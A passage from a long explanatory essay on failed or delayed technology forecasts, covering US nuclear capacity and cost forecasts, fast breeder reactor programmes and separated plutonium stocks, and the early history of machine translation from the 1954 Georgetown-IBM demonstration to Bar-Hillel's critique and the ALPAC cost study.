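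Terzic quotes Strauss's speech with its sentences in a different order, so "fifteen short years" seems to be part of the forecast. In Wellock's version, Strauss was looking back on fifteen years of discoveries. Without those words, the prediction has no date, so nobody can calculate how late it is. It is also poor evidence of what experts believed. Utilities lost money on a much more modest forecast. In 1966 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that reactors ordered that year would make electricity for 25% less than coal.

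### Twelve hundred gigawatts

The best-known official forecast was that the US would have about 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, when it actually had 98. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes the forecast to the Energy Information Administration, the statistical office of the Department of Energy. But Congress did not create that department until 1977, and by then official expectations had fallen well below 1,200 gigawatts.

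*Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994), by the EIA economists Gielecki and Hewlett, gives a different origin. It cites a 1972 Atomic Energy Commission forecast that put capacity in 2000 at between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts. The forecast is very probably from *Nuclear power 1973-2000*, which the commission's forecasting branch published in December 1972. The figure of 1,200 lies near the middle of the range, so it was probably the central case.

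The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* in February 1974. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the AEC's low case that year was 850 gigawatts, and ERDA, which took over the AEC's research, cut it to 625 in 1975. Later figures come from the GAO, Congress's audit office, and from planners at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Forecast made | Made by | Gigawatts in 2000 |
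|---|---|---|
| December 1972 | AEC | 825–1,500 |
| 1974 | AEC | 850 (low case) |
| 1975 | ERDA | 625 (low case) |
| 1979, before the Three Mile Island accident | US government, as GAO reported | 340 |
| about 1980 | NRC | 123 |
| Outcome | | 98 |

Forecasters had corrected almost all of the error by about 1980, twenty years before the target date, but this was too late for the utilities that had ordered reactors in the early 1970s.

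The AEC's 1972 forecast of 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000 assumed that growth would slow by about half. Capacity had doubled about every two years since 1966 and stood at 14 gigawatts at the end of 1972, so it needed to double only about every four years to reach the forecast level. The forecast was still too high by a factor of twelve.

### How utilities came to believe the price

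A reactor costs a lot to build and little to fuel, so its economics depend on the capital cost, usually given in dollars per kilowatt of capacity. In the early 1960s, industry and government agreed that reactors would not compete with fossil fuels until the 1970s. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), a Caltech study, explains how that view changed within three years.

The AEC had helped pay for a series of small reactors, most of them under 100 megawatts. Larger ones were expected to cost less per kilowatt, but no utility wanted to risk building the first. Congress then set aside $20 million to subsidise two larger plants, and Westinghouse agreed to build them for about $180 per kilowatt, compared with $110 to $160 for coal plants.

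In December 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, with no subsidy. Under this "turnkey" contract, the company would design the plant, build it, get it licensed and hand it over at a fixed price. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such offers as loss leaders, meant to put General Electric ahead if demand appeared. On one account, the company's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but break even over three plants as they learned to build them more cheaply. Westinghouse matched the price.

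Montgomery and Quirk count 13 fixed-price plants by mid-1966, while Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), written for the Department of Energy, counts 14. Utilities paid about $1.25 billion for the 13, and an AEC cost model estimated that they cost $2.33 billion to build. Montgomery and Quirk call these estimates educated guesses, but executives of General Electric and Westinghouse separately indicated losses of about $1 billion. General Electric withdrew its fixed-price offer in June 1966, and in practice Westinghouse did the same.

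Orders then rose from 7 reactors in 1965 to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, although most buyers no longer had a price guarantee. Utilities that ordered plants without a guarantee in 1966 expected them to cost $122 per kilowatt, slightly less than the $126 for guaranteed plants ordered that year. They had mistaken the manufacturers' subsidised price for the real cost, and hardly any of them had built a large reactor at their own expense. By April 1976 the estimate for the 1966 plants without a guarantee had risen to $429 per kilowatt.

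Published cost figures prolonged the mistake. Most of the large reactors finished between 1968 and 1971 were fixed-price plants, and their owners reported the price they had paid rather than what the plants cost to build. In 1971 the published cost of a new reactor was about $140 per kilowatt. The average for new plants reached about $430 in 1975 and $560 in 1976. By then utilities had already placed their largest orders, for 38 reactors in 1972 and 37 in 1973.

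Warnings about cost had already appeared. General Electric told its shareholders in 1967 that earlier commitments made to win customers were still affecting earnings. The president of the National Coal Association, whose industry competed with nuclear power, said this showed that coal was more competitive than the fixed prices implied. The AEC's cost estimate for a large plant rose from $135 per kilowatt, which assumed no inflation, to $250 in 1969 and $350 in January 1971. The agency's forecasters published their range of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts almost two years after the last increase.

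Montgomery and Quirk do not think the buyers were foolish. Coal plants were also becoming more expensive, coal prices had begun to rise, and air-quality rules made fossil-fuel plants hard to build. A reactor protected a utility against fuel shortages. A less admirable attraction was that state regulators let a utility earn a return on its invested capital, its "rate base", so an expensive plant raised its allowed profit. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, calls this treatment a de facto insurance policy for utilities that committed to experimental technology.

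### Delay, demand and cancellation

The time from applying for a reactor's construction permit to selling its electricity also grew, from five years in 1967 to nine in 1976. A utility borrows most of the money long before it can sell any electricity, so when a project is slow, the utility pays interest for longer and buys later materials at higher prices. According to Montgomery and Quirk, interest rose from about 17% of a reactor's cost to almost 30%.

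Customers also wanted much less electricity than utilities had expected. Gielecki and Hewlett report that demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. A utility that orders a plant nine years ahead has to forecast demand that far out. Over nine years, demand would have doubled at the old rate but grown by less than a third at the new one. Utilities cancelled 47 reactors between 1970 and 1977, most of them after 1973. No American utility finished a reactor it ordered between 1974 and 1978, the year of the last order.

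If the AEC extrapolated the earlier trend of 8.3% annual growth in electricity use, slower growth in demand accounts for roughly a factor of four in the twelvefold error of its 1972 forecast. From 1973 to 2000, growth at that rate would have multiplied electricity use by 8.6, while the actual rate of 2.9% multiplied it by about 2.2. The remaining factor of three reflects utilities' choice of other kinds of plant. The split isn't clean, because expensive reactors raised electricity prices and so reduced demand. Still, the forecast would have been several times too high even if reactors had come in on budget.

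### What the plants cost

The most careful overrun figures come from an EIA study of 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977, which Gielecki and Hewlett summarise. They are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest as if the plant had been built in one night, and the EIA adjusted them for inflation. The growth in the table is therefore not due to high interest rates or general price rises.

| Construction began | Reactors | First estimate | Estimate when half built | Final cost | Final cost ÷ first estimate |
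|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $414 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $552 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $683 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $824 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $1,065 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

*1982 dollars per kilowatt.*

Utilities learned to estimate higher, but actual costs rose faster than their estimates. Their first estimates for the last group of plants were higher than the final cost of the first group. Even when a plant was 90% complete, they underestimated its final cost by about 14% on average. A forecaster who corrected for the previous group's overrun would still have been too low most of the time, because the ratio of actual to estimated cost grew until the mid-1970s.

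### The dispute over causes

Opponents and supporters of nuclear power agree that regulation added to its cost, but disagree about how much of that regulation was necessary. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to consider every environmental effect of a plant before licensing it, and by October 1972 the ruling had delayed 48 plants. An AEC study found that safety and environmental changes between 1971 and 1973 added about $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a large reactor. The researcher Irvin Bupp argued that opponents had used the licensing process to raise the private cost of a reactor to what they saw as its cost to society. If they were right about the risks, the low prices of the 1960s left out part of that social cost.

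Montgomery and Quirk accept that regulation was the main cause of delay after 1970, but they do not attribute all of the delay to objectors. Permits for uncontested plants took an average of 8.7 months for applications made in 1966 and 28.3 months for those made in 1970, because the AEC's staff could not keep up with the applications. They attribute delays before 1970 mainly to bottlenecks, such as labour trouble and late delivery of pressure vessels, the steel tanks that hold the reactor core. In at least two cases, there was evidence that poor original design had contributed to expensive rebuilding.

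The Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in March 1979, only partly explains why nuclear fission failed to deliver cheap electricity, though it is often blamed. It forced expensive changes to reactors still under construction, but the cost of new plants had already risen several-fold by 1976, and orders had collapsed before the accident.

Gielecki and Hewlett put much of the blame on how the industry built its reactors. Utilities moved from reactors of a few hundred megawatts to 1,000-megawatt ones before they had much experience with the smaller ones. The larger plants should have been cheaper per kilowatt, but they took so much longer to build that the delay cancelled the saving. Most American reactors were also custom-built, so lessons from one site were of limited use at the next. AIER blames government subsidies for the variety of designs and the rush to larger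 plants, though General Electric and Westinghouse sold large plants without a subsidy after 1963.

Evidence from other countries gives some support to the argument about standardisation. France's single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered long series of nearly identical reactors. Its costs rose too, but far less than American ones. South Korea, which also repeated a few designs, is the usual example of falling costs. But both governments wanted reactors and gave objectors few chances to stop them, so the two countries differed from the US in regulation as well as engineering.

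France controlled costs but still overestimated demand for electricity. In 1973 its planners expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours in 1985, and it used 303. Global Chance, a French group critical of the nuclear programme, notes that EDF did not cancel a single order and blames it for lasting overcapacity. American utilities, by contrast, had cancelled reactors they did not need, at great expense.

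### Who paid

Manufacturers paid for the first plants and gained a market by doing so. After 1966, utilities carried the risk of overruns and passed most of it on to their customers, because regulators normally let them recover their costs. That arrangement broke down in the early 1980s, when utilities asked for very large rate increases to pay for new and cancelled plants. Some state commissions refused to let them charge customers the full cost, so shareholders bore the rest, and several utilities went bankrupt or came close.

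The most famous failure was that of the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities in Washington State, which tried to build five reactors at the same time. It postponed unit 1 when the reactor was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. It cancelled units 4 and 5 in 1982. Eighty-eight utilities had signed contracts to pay for those two units whether or not they ever produced electricity, but in June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities among them had lacked the authority to sign. That summer the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in American history up to then.

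Holders of the bonds for units 1, 2 and 3 continued to be paid, although two of those three reactors were never finished either. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, had backed those bonds and recovered the cost from its electricity customers. Both groups of investors had lent to the same builder, in the same years, for the same technology, but different parties had promised to pay them if the reactors failed.

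Completed reactors did better than almost anyone expected. In 1992 a nuclear plant cost about as much to run as a fossil-fuel plant, and Gielecki and Hewlett reported an Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast that capacity would shrink to 91 gigawatts by 2010. Instead, owners learned to keep their reactors running more of the time. In 1993, 109 reactors produced 610 billion kilowatt-hours. In 2000, according to the EIA, 104 reactors produced 754 billion, about 88% of what they could have made at full power all year. Regulators began to extend licences beyond the original 40 years. *A much better outlook*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reported that by 2004 the EIA expected no American reactor to retire within its forecast period. Capacity in 2010 was about 101 gigawatts.

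A reactor could be a bad investment for its builders but a good one for whoever owned it twenty years later. In an extreme case, the builders of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor sold it in 1999 for about $100 million, most of which was for the fuel.

### Recent plants and the demand from data centres

American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, and their next projects had many of the same problems as the earlier ones. Georgia Power and its partners planned to finish two Westinghouse reactors at Vogtle in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. The reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, at a cost of more than $30 billion. Two South Carolina utilities abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's final cost was more than twice the original estimate, as it was for the reactors begun in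 1966, though the Vogtle figures include interest and inflation and the EIA's figures for the 1966 reactors do not.

The new buyers are technology companies that need electricity for AI data centres. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged Three Mile Island reactor for twenty years. The reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its present owner, Constellation, plans to restart it. Google has agreed to buy power from small reactors developed by Kairos Power, with the first due by 2030. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements that could supply it with up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, partly from existing plants and partly from designs that no company has yet built commercially.

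Existing reactors and new ones carry very different risks. A restarted plant has a known design and output, and someone else paid for most of it decades ago. The prices of the new small reactors are still estimates, as Oyster Creek's cost was in 1963. Both kinds of contract depend on data centres using as much electricity as their owners now expect. The utilities that ordered 75 reactors in 1972 and 1973 also had a demand forecast that recent growth seemed to support.

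The risk is divided differently this time. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity, so Constellation has to manage the cost of the restart. Amazon is paying for early work on a group of small reactors in Washington State with Energy Northwest, as the Washington Public Power Supply System has been called since the late 1990s. The reactors would stand next to the only plant the Supply System finished.

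## Fast breeder reactors and the plutonium separated for them

The first reactor to generate electricity was a breeder, Experimental Breeder Reactor-I in Idaho, which lit four 200-watt bulbs on 20 December 1951. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that the reactor had bred plutonium from uranium. Breeder engineers thus had proof that their idea worked about a decade after the first nuclear reactor, while fusion researchers waited some 70 years for proof of theirs. Even so, no country has made breeders a competitive source of electricity.

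Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, which splits easily, and 99.3% uranium-238, which ordinary reactors hardly use. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239, which also splits easily. Whether a reactor makes more fuel than it burns depends on how many neutrons it can spare for this. *Energy from breeder reactors* (Culler and Harms, May 1972) gave figures for a large breeder. Each fuel nucleus it consumes yields 2.95 neutrons. One consumes the next fuel nucleus, which keeps the reaction going. About 0.3 leak out or end up in steel, coolant and waste, and about 0.2 split uranium-238 directly. The remaining 1.42 turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The reactor therefore makes 1.42 fuel nuclei for each one it uses, against about 0.6 in an ordinary water-cooled reactor. Culler and Harms estimated that breeders could extract up to 70% of the energy in uranium, and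 ordinary reactors less than 2%.

Breeding works best with fast neutrons, and water slows neutrons down, so nearly all breeders used liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium burns in air, reacts violently with water and becomes radioactive in the core. The plant therefore needs a second sodium loop between the core and the steam generator, where only thin metal separates hot sodium from water. Before a repair inside the reactor, workers may spend months or years removing the fuel and flushing out the sodium. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, tried sodium in a submarine and gave it up in 1956. He called such reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair.

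### The expected shortage of uranium

Planners accepted these difficulties because they expected nuclear power to grow so fast that cheap uranium would run out, and they expected breeders to cost little more than ordinary reactors. Culler and Harms of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Harms managed the breeder programme, assumed that the United States would have 930 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. This was in line with official forecasts of the time but more than nine times the actual figure. They calculated that without breeders the price of uranium ore would rise from less than $10 a pound to between $30 and $50 by about 2007.

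Governments set their dates accordingly. The main source for what followed is *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010), a set of national histories written for a panel of arms-control experts that wants less plutonium in the world. The histories quote the official forecasts at length.

| Forecast made | Country | Commercial breeders expected | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
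| 1956 | Japan | 1970 | 14 |
| 1963 | Britain | 1975 at the earliest | 12 |
| 1967 | Japan | 1980 | 13 |
| 1969 | US | 1984 | 15 |
| 1984 | Britain | about 2015 | 31 |
| 1987 | Japan | 2020–2030 | 33–43 |
| 2006 | Japan | 2050 or later | at least 44 |

Japan's forecast date for commercial breeders moved back 80 years over 50 years, a slip of 1.6 years for each year that passed, and Britain's moved back 40 years over 21, a slip of 1.9. The boldest forecast came from André Giraud, head of the French atomic energy commission, who in December 1976 predicted 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000, 20 of them in France, and 2,766 the size of the largest French design by 2025.

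All three assumptions failed, and the first failure helped cause the second. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast up to 4,450 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (Dittmar, 2009) reports only 370 gigawatts in 2009. Between 1973 and 1976 the price of uranium rose from $6 to $40 a pound, which seemed to confirm the shortage. But Cochran and colleagues attribute the peak to the expected boom in reactors, so the forecast was partly responsible for the price. When the boom failed to come, owners sold off their stockpiles, and by the mid-1980s uranium cost about $15 a pound.

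The third assumption, that breeders would be affordable, was also wrong. This would have defeated the plan even if uranium had become fairly scarce, because uranium is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Demonstration breeders typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as water-cooled reactors. If mass production cut the difference to 25%, or about $1,000 per kilowatt, the extra capital cost would still add 1.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour, at a 10% annual charge and 90% output. Uranium at $130 a kilogram adds 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in an ordinary reactor. Even if the breeder's fuel were free, uranium would have to cost more than $500 a kilogram before the breeder became cheaper. Apart from two peaks, the uranium price had stayed below $50 a kilogram since 1970.

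The AEC assumed until late 1975 that breeders would become as cheap to build as ordinary reactors within 15 years. In 1977 US officials instead assumed that breeders would always cost 25 to 75% more.

### Four national programmes

The American demonstration plant was the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee. In 1972 the AEC expected it to cost $699 million and start in 1979. By 1974 the estimate had reached $1.7 billion. That year India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium separated for its breeder programme. President Carter tried to cancel Clinch River in 1977, partly because of that explosion and partly because his advisers thought the AEC had greatly exaggerated the need for breeders. Congress kept paying, so the project ordered and warehoused components for a plant it could not begin to build. President Reagan revived the licensing in 1981. By September 1983 the project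 had spent about $1.7 billion and its estimated cost had passed $4 billion. Congress cut off funding the next month.

Britain built a prototype breeder at Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland. In 1967 a parliamentary committee expected it to produce power in 1971, but the reactor did not start up until March 1974. Leaks in the steam generators then kept it mostly idle, and in its first ten years it produced 9.9% of the electricity it could have made. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the programme, had hoped to begin a full-size commercial breeder in 1974, but never did. By 1984 Britain had spent £2.4 billion on the programme, in 1982–83 prices. The government cut the yearly budget from £105 million to £10 million in 1988, and the prototype closed in 1994.

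The French had better luck with their prototype, Phénix, which ran well from 1973 until the end of the 1980s. They followed it with the 1,200-megawatt Superphénix, the only commercial-size breeder anyone has built. Work on the site began in 1976, and the plant joined the grid in January 1986. A sodium leak in the fuel-storage tank stopped it for almost two years, heavy snow collapsed the turbine hall roof, and courts twice struck down its licence. It last generated electricity in December 1996, having produced less than 7% of its possible output, and the government abandoned it in 1998. It cost about 65 billion francs in total, including dismantling, or $14 billion in 2007 money.

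Superphénix produced almost half of its electricity in its final year, so its defenders can argue that it was closed for political reasons just as it began to work. Closing it was the first point in the election platform of the Greens, who joined the government in 1997. Reliable operation would not have made the plant economical, though, because the French atomic energy commission itself estimated that it had cost 2.6 times as much per kilowatt as an ordinary reactor.

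Japan's prototype, Monju, started in 1994 after its construction cost had grown from 400 to 590 billion yen. In December 1995 a temperature sensor broke, and sodium leaked out and burned. The operator tried to cover up the accident, and the scandal and lawsuits kept the reactor shut for more than 14 years. The government decided in 2016 to dismantle it. Joyo, the country's small experimental fast reactor, has not run since 2007. In April 2026 its operator postponed the restart for the second time (Jiji Press, *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*).

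### Russia and India

Russia is the main counterexample. Its BN-600 reactor has fed the grid since 1980, and Dittmar, a sceptic about breeders, puts its average availability at about 74%. The reactor had 27 sodium leaks and 14 sodium fires by 1997, but its steam generators were in separate bunkers, with a spare, so operators could repair one while the reactor ran. The larger BN-800 joined the grid in December 2015. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter for Cochran and colleagues, considers most of the technical problems solved and rejects the pessimism of their overview.

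These plants show that engineers can run large sodium-cooled reactors for decades, but not that breeding is economical. BN-600 runs mainly on enriched uranium, and according to Dittmar its designers intended it to use more fuel than it makes. Russian engineers estimated that BN-800 would cost about 40% more per kilowatt than their standard water-cooled reactor. In the early 1980s the Soviet government planned to build five BN-800s in the Urals.

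India still expected a uranium shortage after most Western countries had stopped worrying about one. In 2010 it expected to finish its 500-megawatt prototype breeder that year, but engineers did not begin loading fuel until March 2024. Electricity may not be India's only motive, since it has kept its breeders outside international inspection and the prototype could make 90 to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. France used its Phénix breeder to make such plutonium.

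### Why construction continued

By the mid-1980s uranium was cheap and orders for ordinary reactors had collapsed, but Efimenko, O'Hara and Laue found in *World status of fast reactor development* that almost a dozen countries still had major breeder programmes. Germany finished its SNR-300 breeder in 1985 but never switched it on.

Part of the explanation is who bore the cost. At Clinch River the utilities had promised a fixed sum, about $340 million with interest by 1983, and the government had to cover almost all of the overrun, so the utilities lost little by staying in as the cost grew. In Britain the Atomic Energy Authority spent public research money for three decades, but when it wanted the state electricity board to buy a commercial breeder, the board offered a site and no capital. A 1974 paper by one of the board's physicists had estimated that a rapid switch to breeders would save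 at most 5% of the cost of a nuclear system, and only if breeders were as cheap to build as other reactors.

Officials also justified each new stage by comparing only future costs with future benefits. In 1984 the Authority's chairman, Sir Peter Hirsch, told Parliament that another £1.3 billion of development would bring benefits worth several billion. Officials were right to leave out the money already spent, since stopping would not recover it. But their estimate of the benefits was weak because it depended on uranium prices rising and breeders entering service from about 2015.

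Other interests developed around the programmes. Tatsujiro Suzuki, who wrote the Japanese chapter for Cochran and colleagues, points to a public corporation with a legal duty to develop breeders, yearly government payments that made towns near nuclear plants want the plants to stay open, and a supervising commission that usually endorsed whatever the researchers proposed. Once uranium was plentiful, supporters also began promoting fast reactors as a way to destroy long-lived nuclear waste.

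Some of the attachment to breeders was less calculating. Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge, recalled in 1981 that an inexhaustible source of energy had seemed to him "a way to save mankind", and he compared his own spirit to Ayatollah Khomeini's. IEER, an American institute critical of nuclear power, has published the recording.

### The separated plutonium

A breeder reactor needs an initial load of plutonium before it can produce more. The core of Superphénix held 5.8 tonnes, and spent fuel from ordinary reactors is about 1% plutonium, so filling the core took the plutonium from some 580 tonnes of spent fuel. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, are slow to build and master. The French operator needed eleven years to reach the planned rate with fuel from water-cooled reactors. Countries that expected breeders in the 1980s therefore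 had reason to start building these plants early.

The reprocessing plants kept running without the breeders. In 1997, the year after Superphénix stopped, the French plants separated about 17 tonnes of plutonium, roughly as much as all French breeders had used in their lifetimes. About half of the fuel the plants processed belonged to foreign customers. Britain built a large new reprocessing plant, THORP, partly to supply its future breeders. By 2010 the world had about 250 tonnes of separated civil plutonium.

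France salvaged some of the investment by mixing plutonium with uranium into "MOX" fuel for ordinary reactors. Burning MOX uses up only about a third of the plutonium and leaves the rest harder to burn. In 2011 the British government provisionally chose to turn its plutonium stockpile into MOX, the same year the country's only MOX plant closed.

The British stock is now the largest in the world. At the end of 2023 it stood at 140.9 tonnes, of which 24.1 belonged to other countries, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025). The whole stock would fill about 24 cores the size of Superphénix's. In January 2025 the government decided to immobilise the British-owned part, locking it into a solid from which it is hard to recover, and eventually to bury it. Ministers told Parliament that no British reactor project uses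 plutonium fuel, according to Parallel Parliament's *Plutonium* (2025). The minister Michael Shanks also argued that storing it indefinitely would leave later generations with the security risk, in a statement quoted in World Nuclear News's *UK opts for disposal of plutonium inventory*.

*Inside The Controversial Decision To Rid The UK Of Its Plutonium Stores* (Fraser, 2025) describes the row the decision caused in Whitehall over whether the stock is waste or a national asset. There is a real case for keeping it, since uranium could become expensive, Russia has shown that fast reactors can run, and nobody can easily recover plutonium from the waste form. The IAEA adds that fast reactors can burn isotopes that ordinary reactors leave as waste. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1996 that doing this would cost a great deal for little benefit, and that reducing the world's stock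 of these isotopes by 99% would take centuries.

Burying the separated plutonium also gives up less than it seems to, because unreprocessed spent fuel still contains plutonium that a country could extract if it wanted breeders in 2060. The early investment gave a head start of perhaps a decade or two, and it has required decades of guarded storage.

Japan still insists on reprocessing, although it already owns enough plutonium for thousands of bombs, according to AP's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). Of that plutonium, 21.7 tonnes is held in Britain. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which is meant to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, was first due in 1997. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports that its completion was still uncertain in September 2026 after repeated postponements.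 The cooling pools at Japanese power stations are almost 80% full, and abandoning the plant would leave the utilities without an official destination for their spent fuel.

Disposal is slow too. The British government allocated £154 million to it in August 2025. By December, Sellafield, the site in north-west England that stores the plutonium, had turned the first can of plutonium residue into a stable waste form, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *A step toward the disposition of UK civilian plutonium* (2025). About 400 cans of residue are waiting for the same treatment, and engineers are still developing a method for the rest of the stockpile.

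## Machine translation from 1954 to today

Unlike fusion power, cheap nuclear electricity and competitive breeder reactors, machine translation has arrived, and anyone with a phone can use it for free. Its delay can therefore be calculated, but it ranges from about four years to about six decades, depending on how good the translation has to be.

### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The *New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next day. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials, arranged it with IBM. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic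 and left convinced that the field needed a practical trial.

The system had a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings, and six rules. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* lists 65 sentences linked to the experiment, most of them short statements about chemistry. The Georgetown team had chosen the sentences beforehand.

Each dictionary item had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean coal or angle. Its code made the machine check the next item, the ending, for the number 221 or 222. The ending of *ugla* carried 222, so the machine took the second equivalent, angle. The ending of *uglya* carried 221, which gave coal. The ending *-a* also had two equivalents, "of" and no word at all. The machine checked the stem for another code, did not find it, and printed "of" in front of the noun.

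The method worked because the team had picked sentences in which a neighbouring item settled each choice. The sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins accepts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the chemistry part could have grown a little, since new substances fitted the same sentence patterns. But the sentences on general subjects mostly used dictionary entries that served only one sentence each. To extend the system, linguists would have had to work out which words affect which others. A dictionary of 250 items has 62,500 possible pairs of neighbours, and one of 20,000 words has 400 million. Dostert told reporters that about 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Researchers at his university soon abandoned the 1954 approach and split into four groups with different methods.

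After the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration, Léon Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence", between 1957 and 1959, computers might well be converting meaning between several languages "in important functional areas". He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight. Newspapers went further. The *Christian Science Monitor* expected machines to translate all languages "with equal aplomb" within a few years. The *New York Herald Tribune* reported that the machine would eventually cope with a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" before going home to do housework, but Hutchins found no evidence that the researchers had said so.

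Other researchers disliked the publicity, but it helped bring money into the field. The CIA began funding Georgetown in 1956, partly because Soviet scientists had started similar work on the Georgetown design. Hutchins thinks sponsors gave more money and asked fewer questions than they should have.

### Bar-Hillel's argument

In 1951, MIT hired the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to survey the prospects for machine translation, the first appointment of its kind. In 1954 he wrote that no machine would ever produce an acceptable translation of real literature, though he had hopes for technical prose, as Time's *Translation Trouble* reported.

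By 1960 Bar-Hillel had given up on fully automatic, high-quality translation, even for technical texts. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives the example of Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most other languages have separate words for the two. Every reader knows which is meant, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work it out.

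Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had thought that a program could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that only an intelligent reader can do this. The words around "pen" don't settle which meaning is intended. The reader works it out by knowing how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, and the dictionary and the grammar don't contain that information.

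Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He thought this meant supplying a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

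He did not know how often such sentences occur, and admitted that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they sometimes occur, a person has to check the translation.

Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept overestimating their progress. Suppose a 20-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English translations because many of its words can be rendered in more than one way. A program that settles 16 of the words and leaves three renderings for each of the other four cuts the number to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The job looks nearly done, but the remaining four words are the hard ones, and Bar-Hillel expected them to take many times the effort already spent.

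Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could have it. Today's language models easily choose the right meaning of "pen". They learned the relevant facts from enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write an encyclopedia for them. In his earlier paper, he predicted only that good automatic translation would not come "in the foreseeable future", which was true for over half a century. Bar-Hillel (1962) made the riskier claim that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified people, even for scientific texts.

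Bar-Hillel was himself too optimistic about commercial translation by machines and human editors working together. A section heading in his 1960 paper, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, describes it as attainable in the near future. A few years later, a committee checked how well it worked.

### What ALPAC measured

The US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for most American research on machine translation. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them. Its main test case was the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, where a computer translated about 100,000 Russian words a day and people then corrected the English.

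ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives the cost of the division's machine translation as $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overheads and equipment. The division's own human translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used thousands of freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. An English translation has more words than the Russian original, so the real difference was a little smaller. Hutchins's *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (2005) says ALPAC concluded that machine translation was twice as expensive as human translation, but this fits only the comparison with the Joint Publications Research Service.

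A document took 109 days on average to pass through the Air Force's machine translation system, or 44 days if it had high priority, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the delay came from queues, editing and page assembly. The last two also made up about 70% of the cost, so a faster computer would have saved little time or money.

The American Institutes for Research had tested how well people read machine translations of Russian documents. The table shows how much worse readers did with these than with human translations of the same documents.

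| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited machine output | 10% lower | 21% lower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited machine output | 3% lower | 11% lower | 13% lower |
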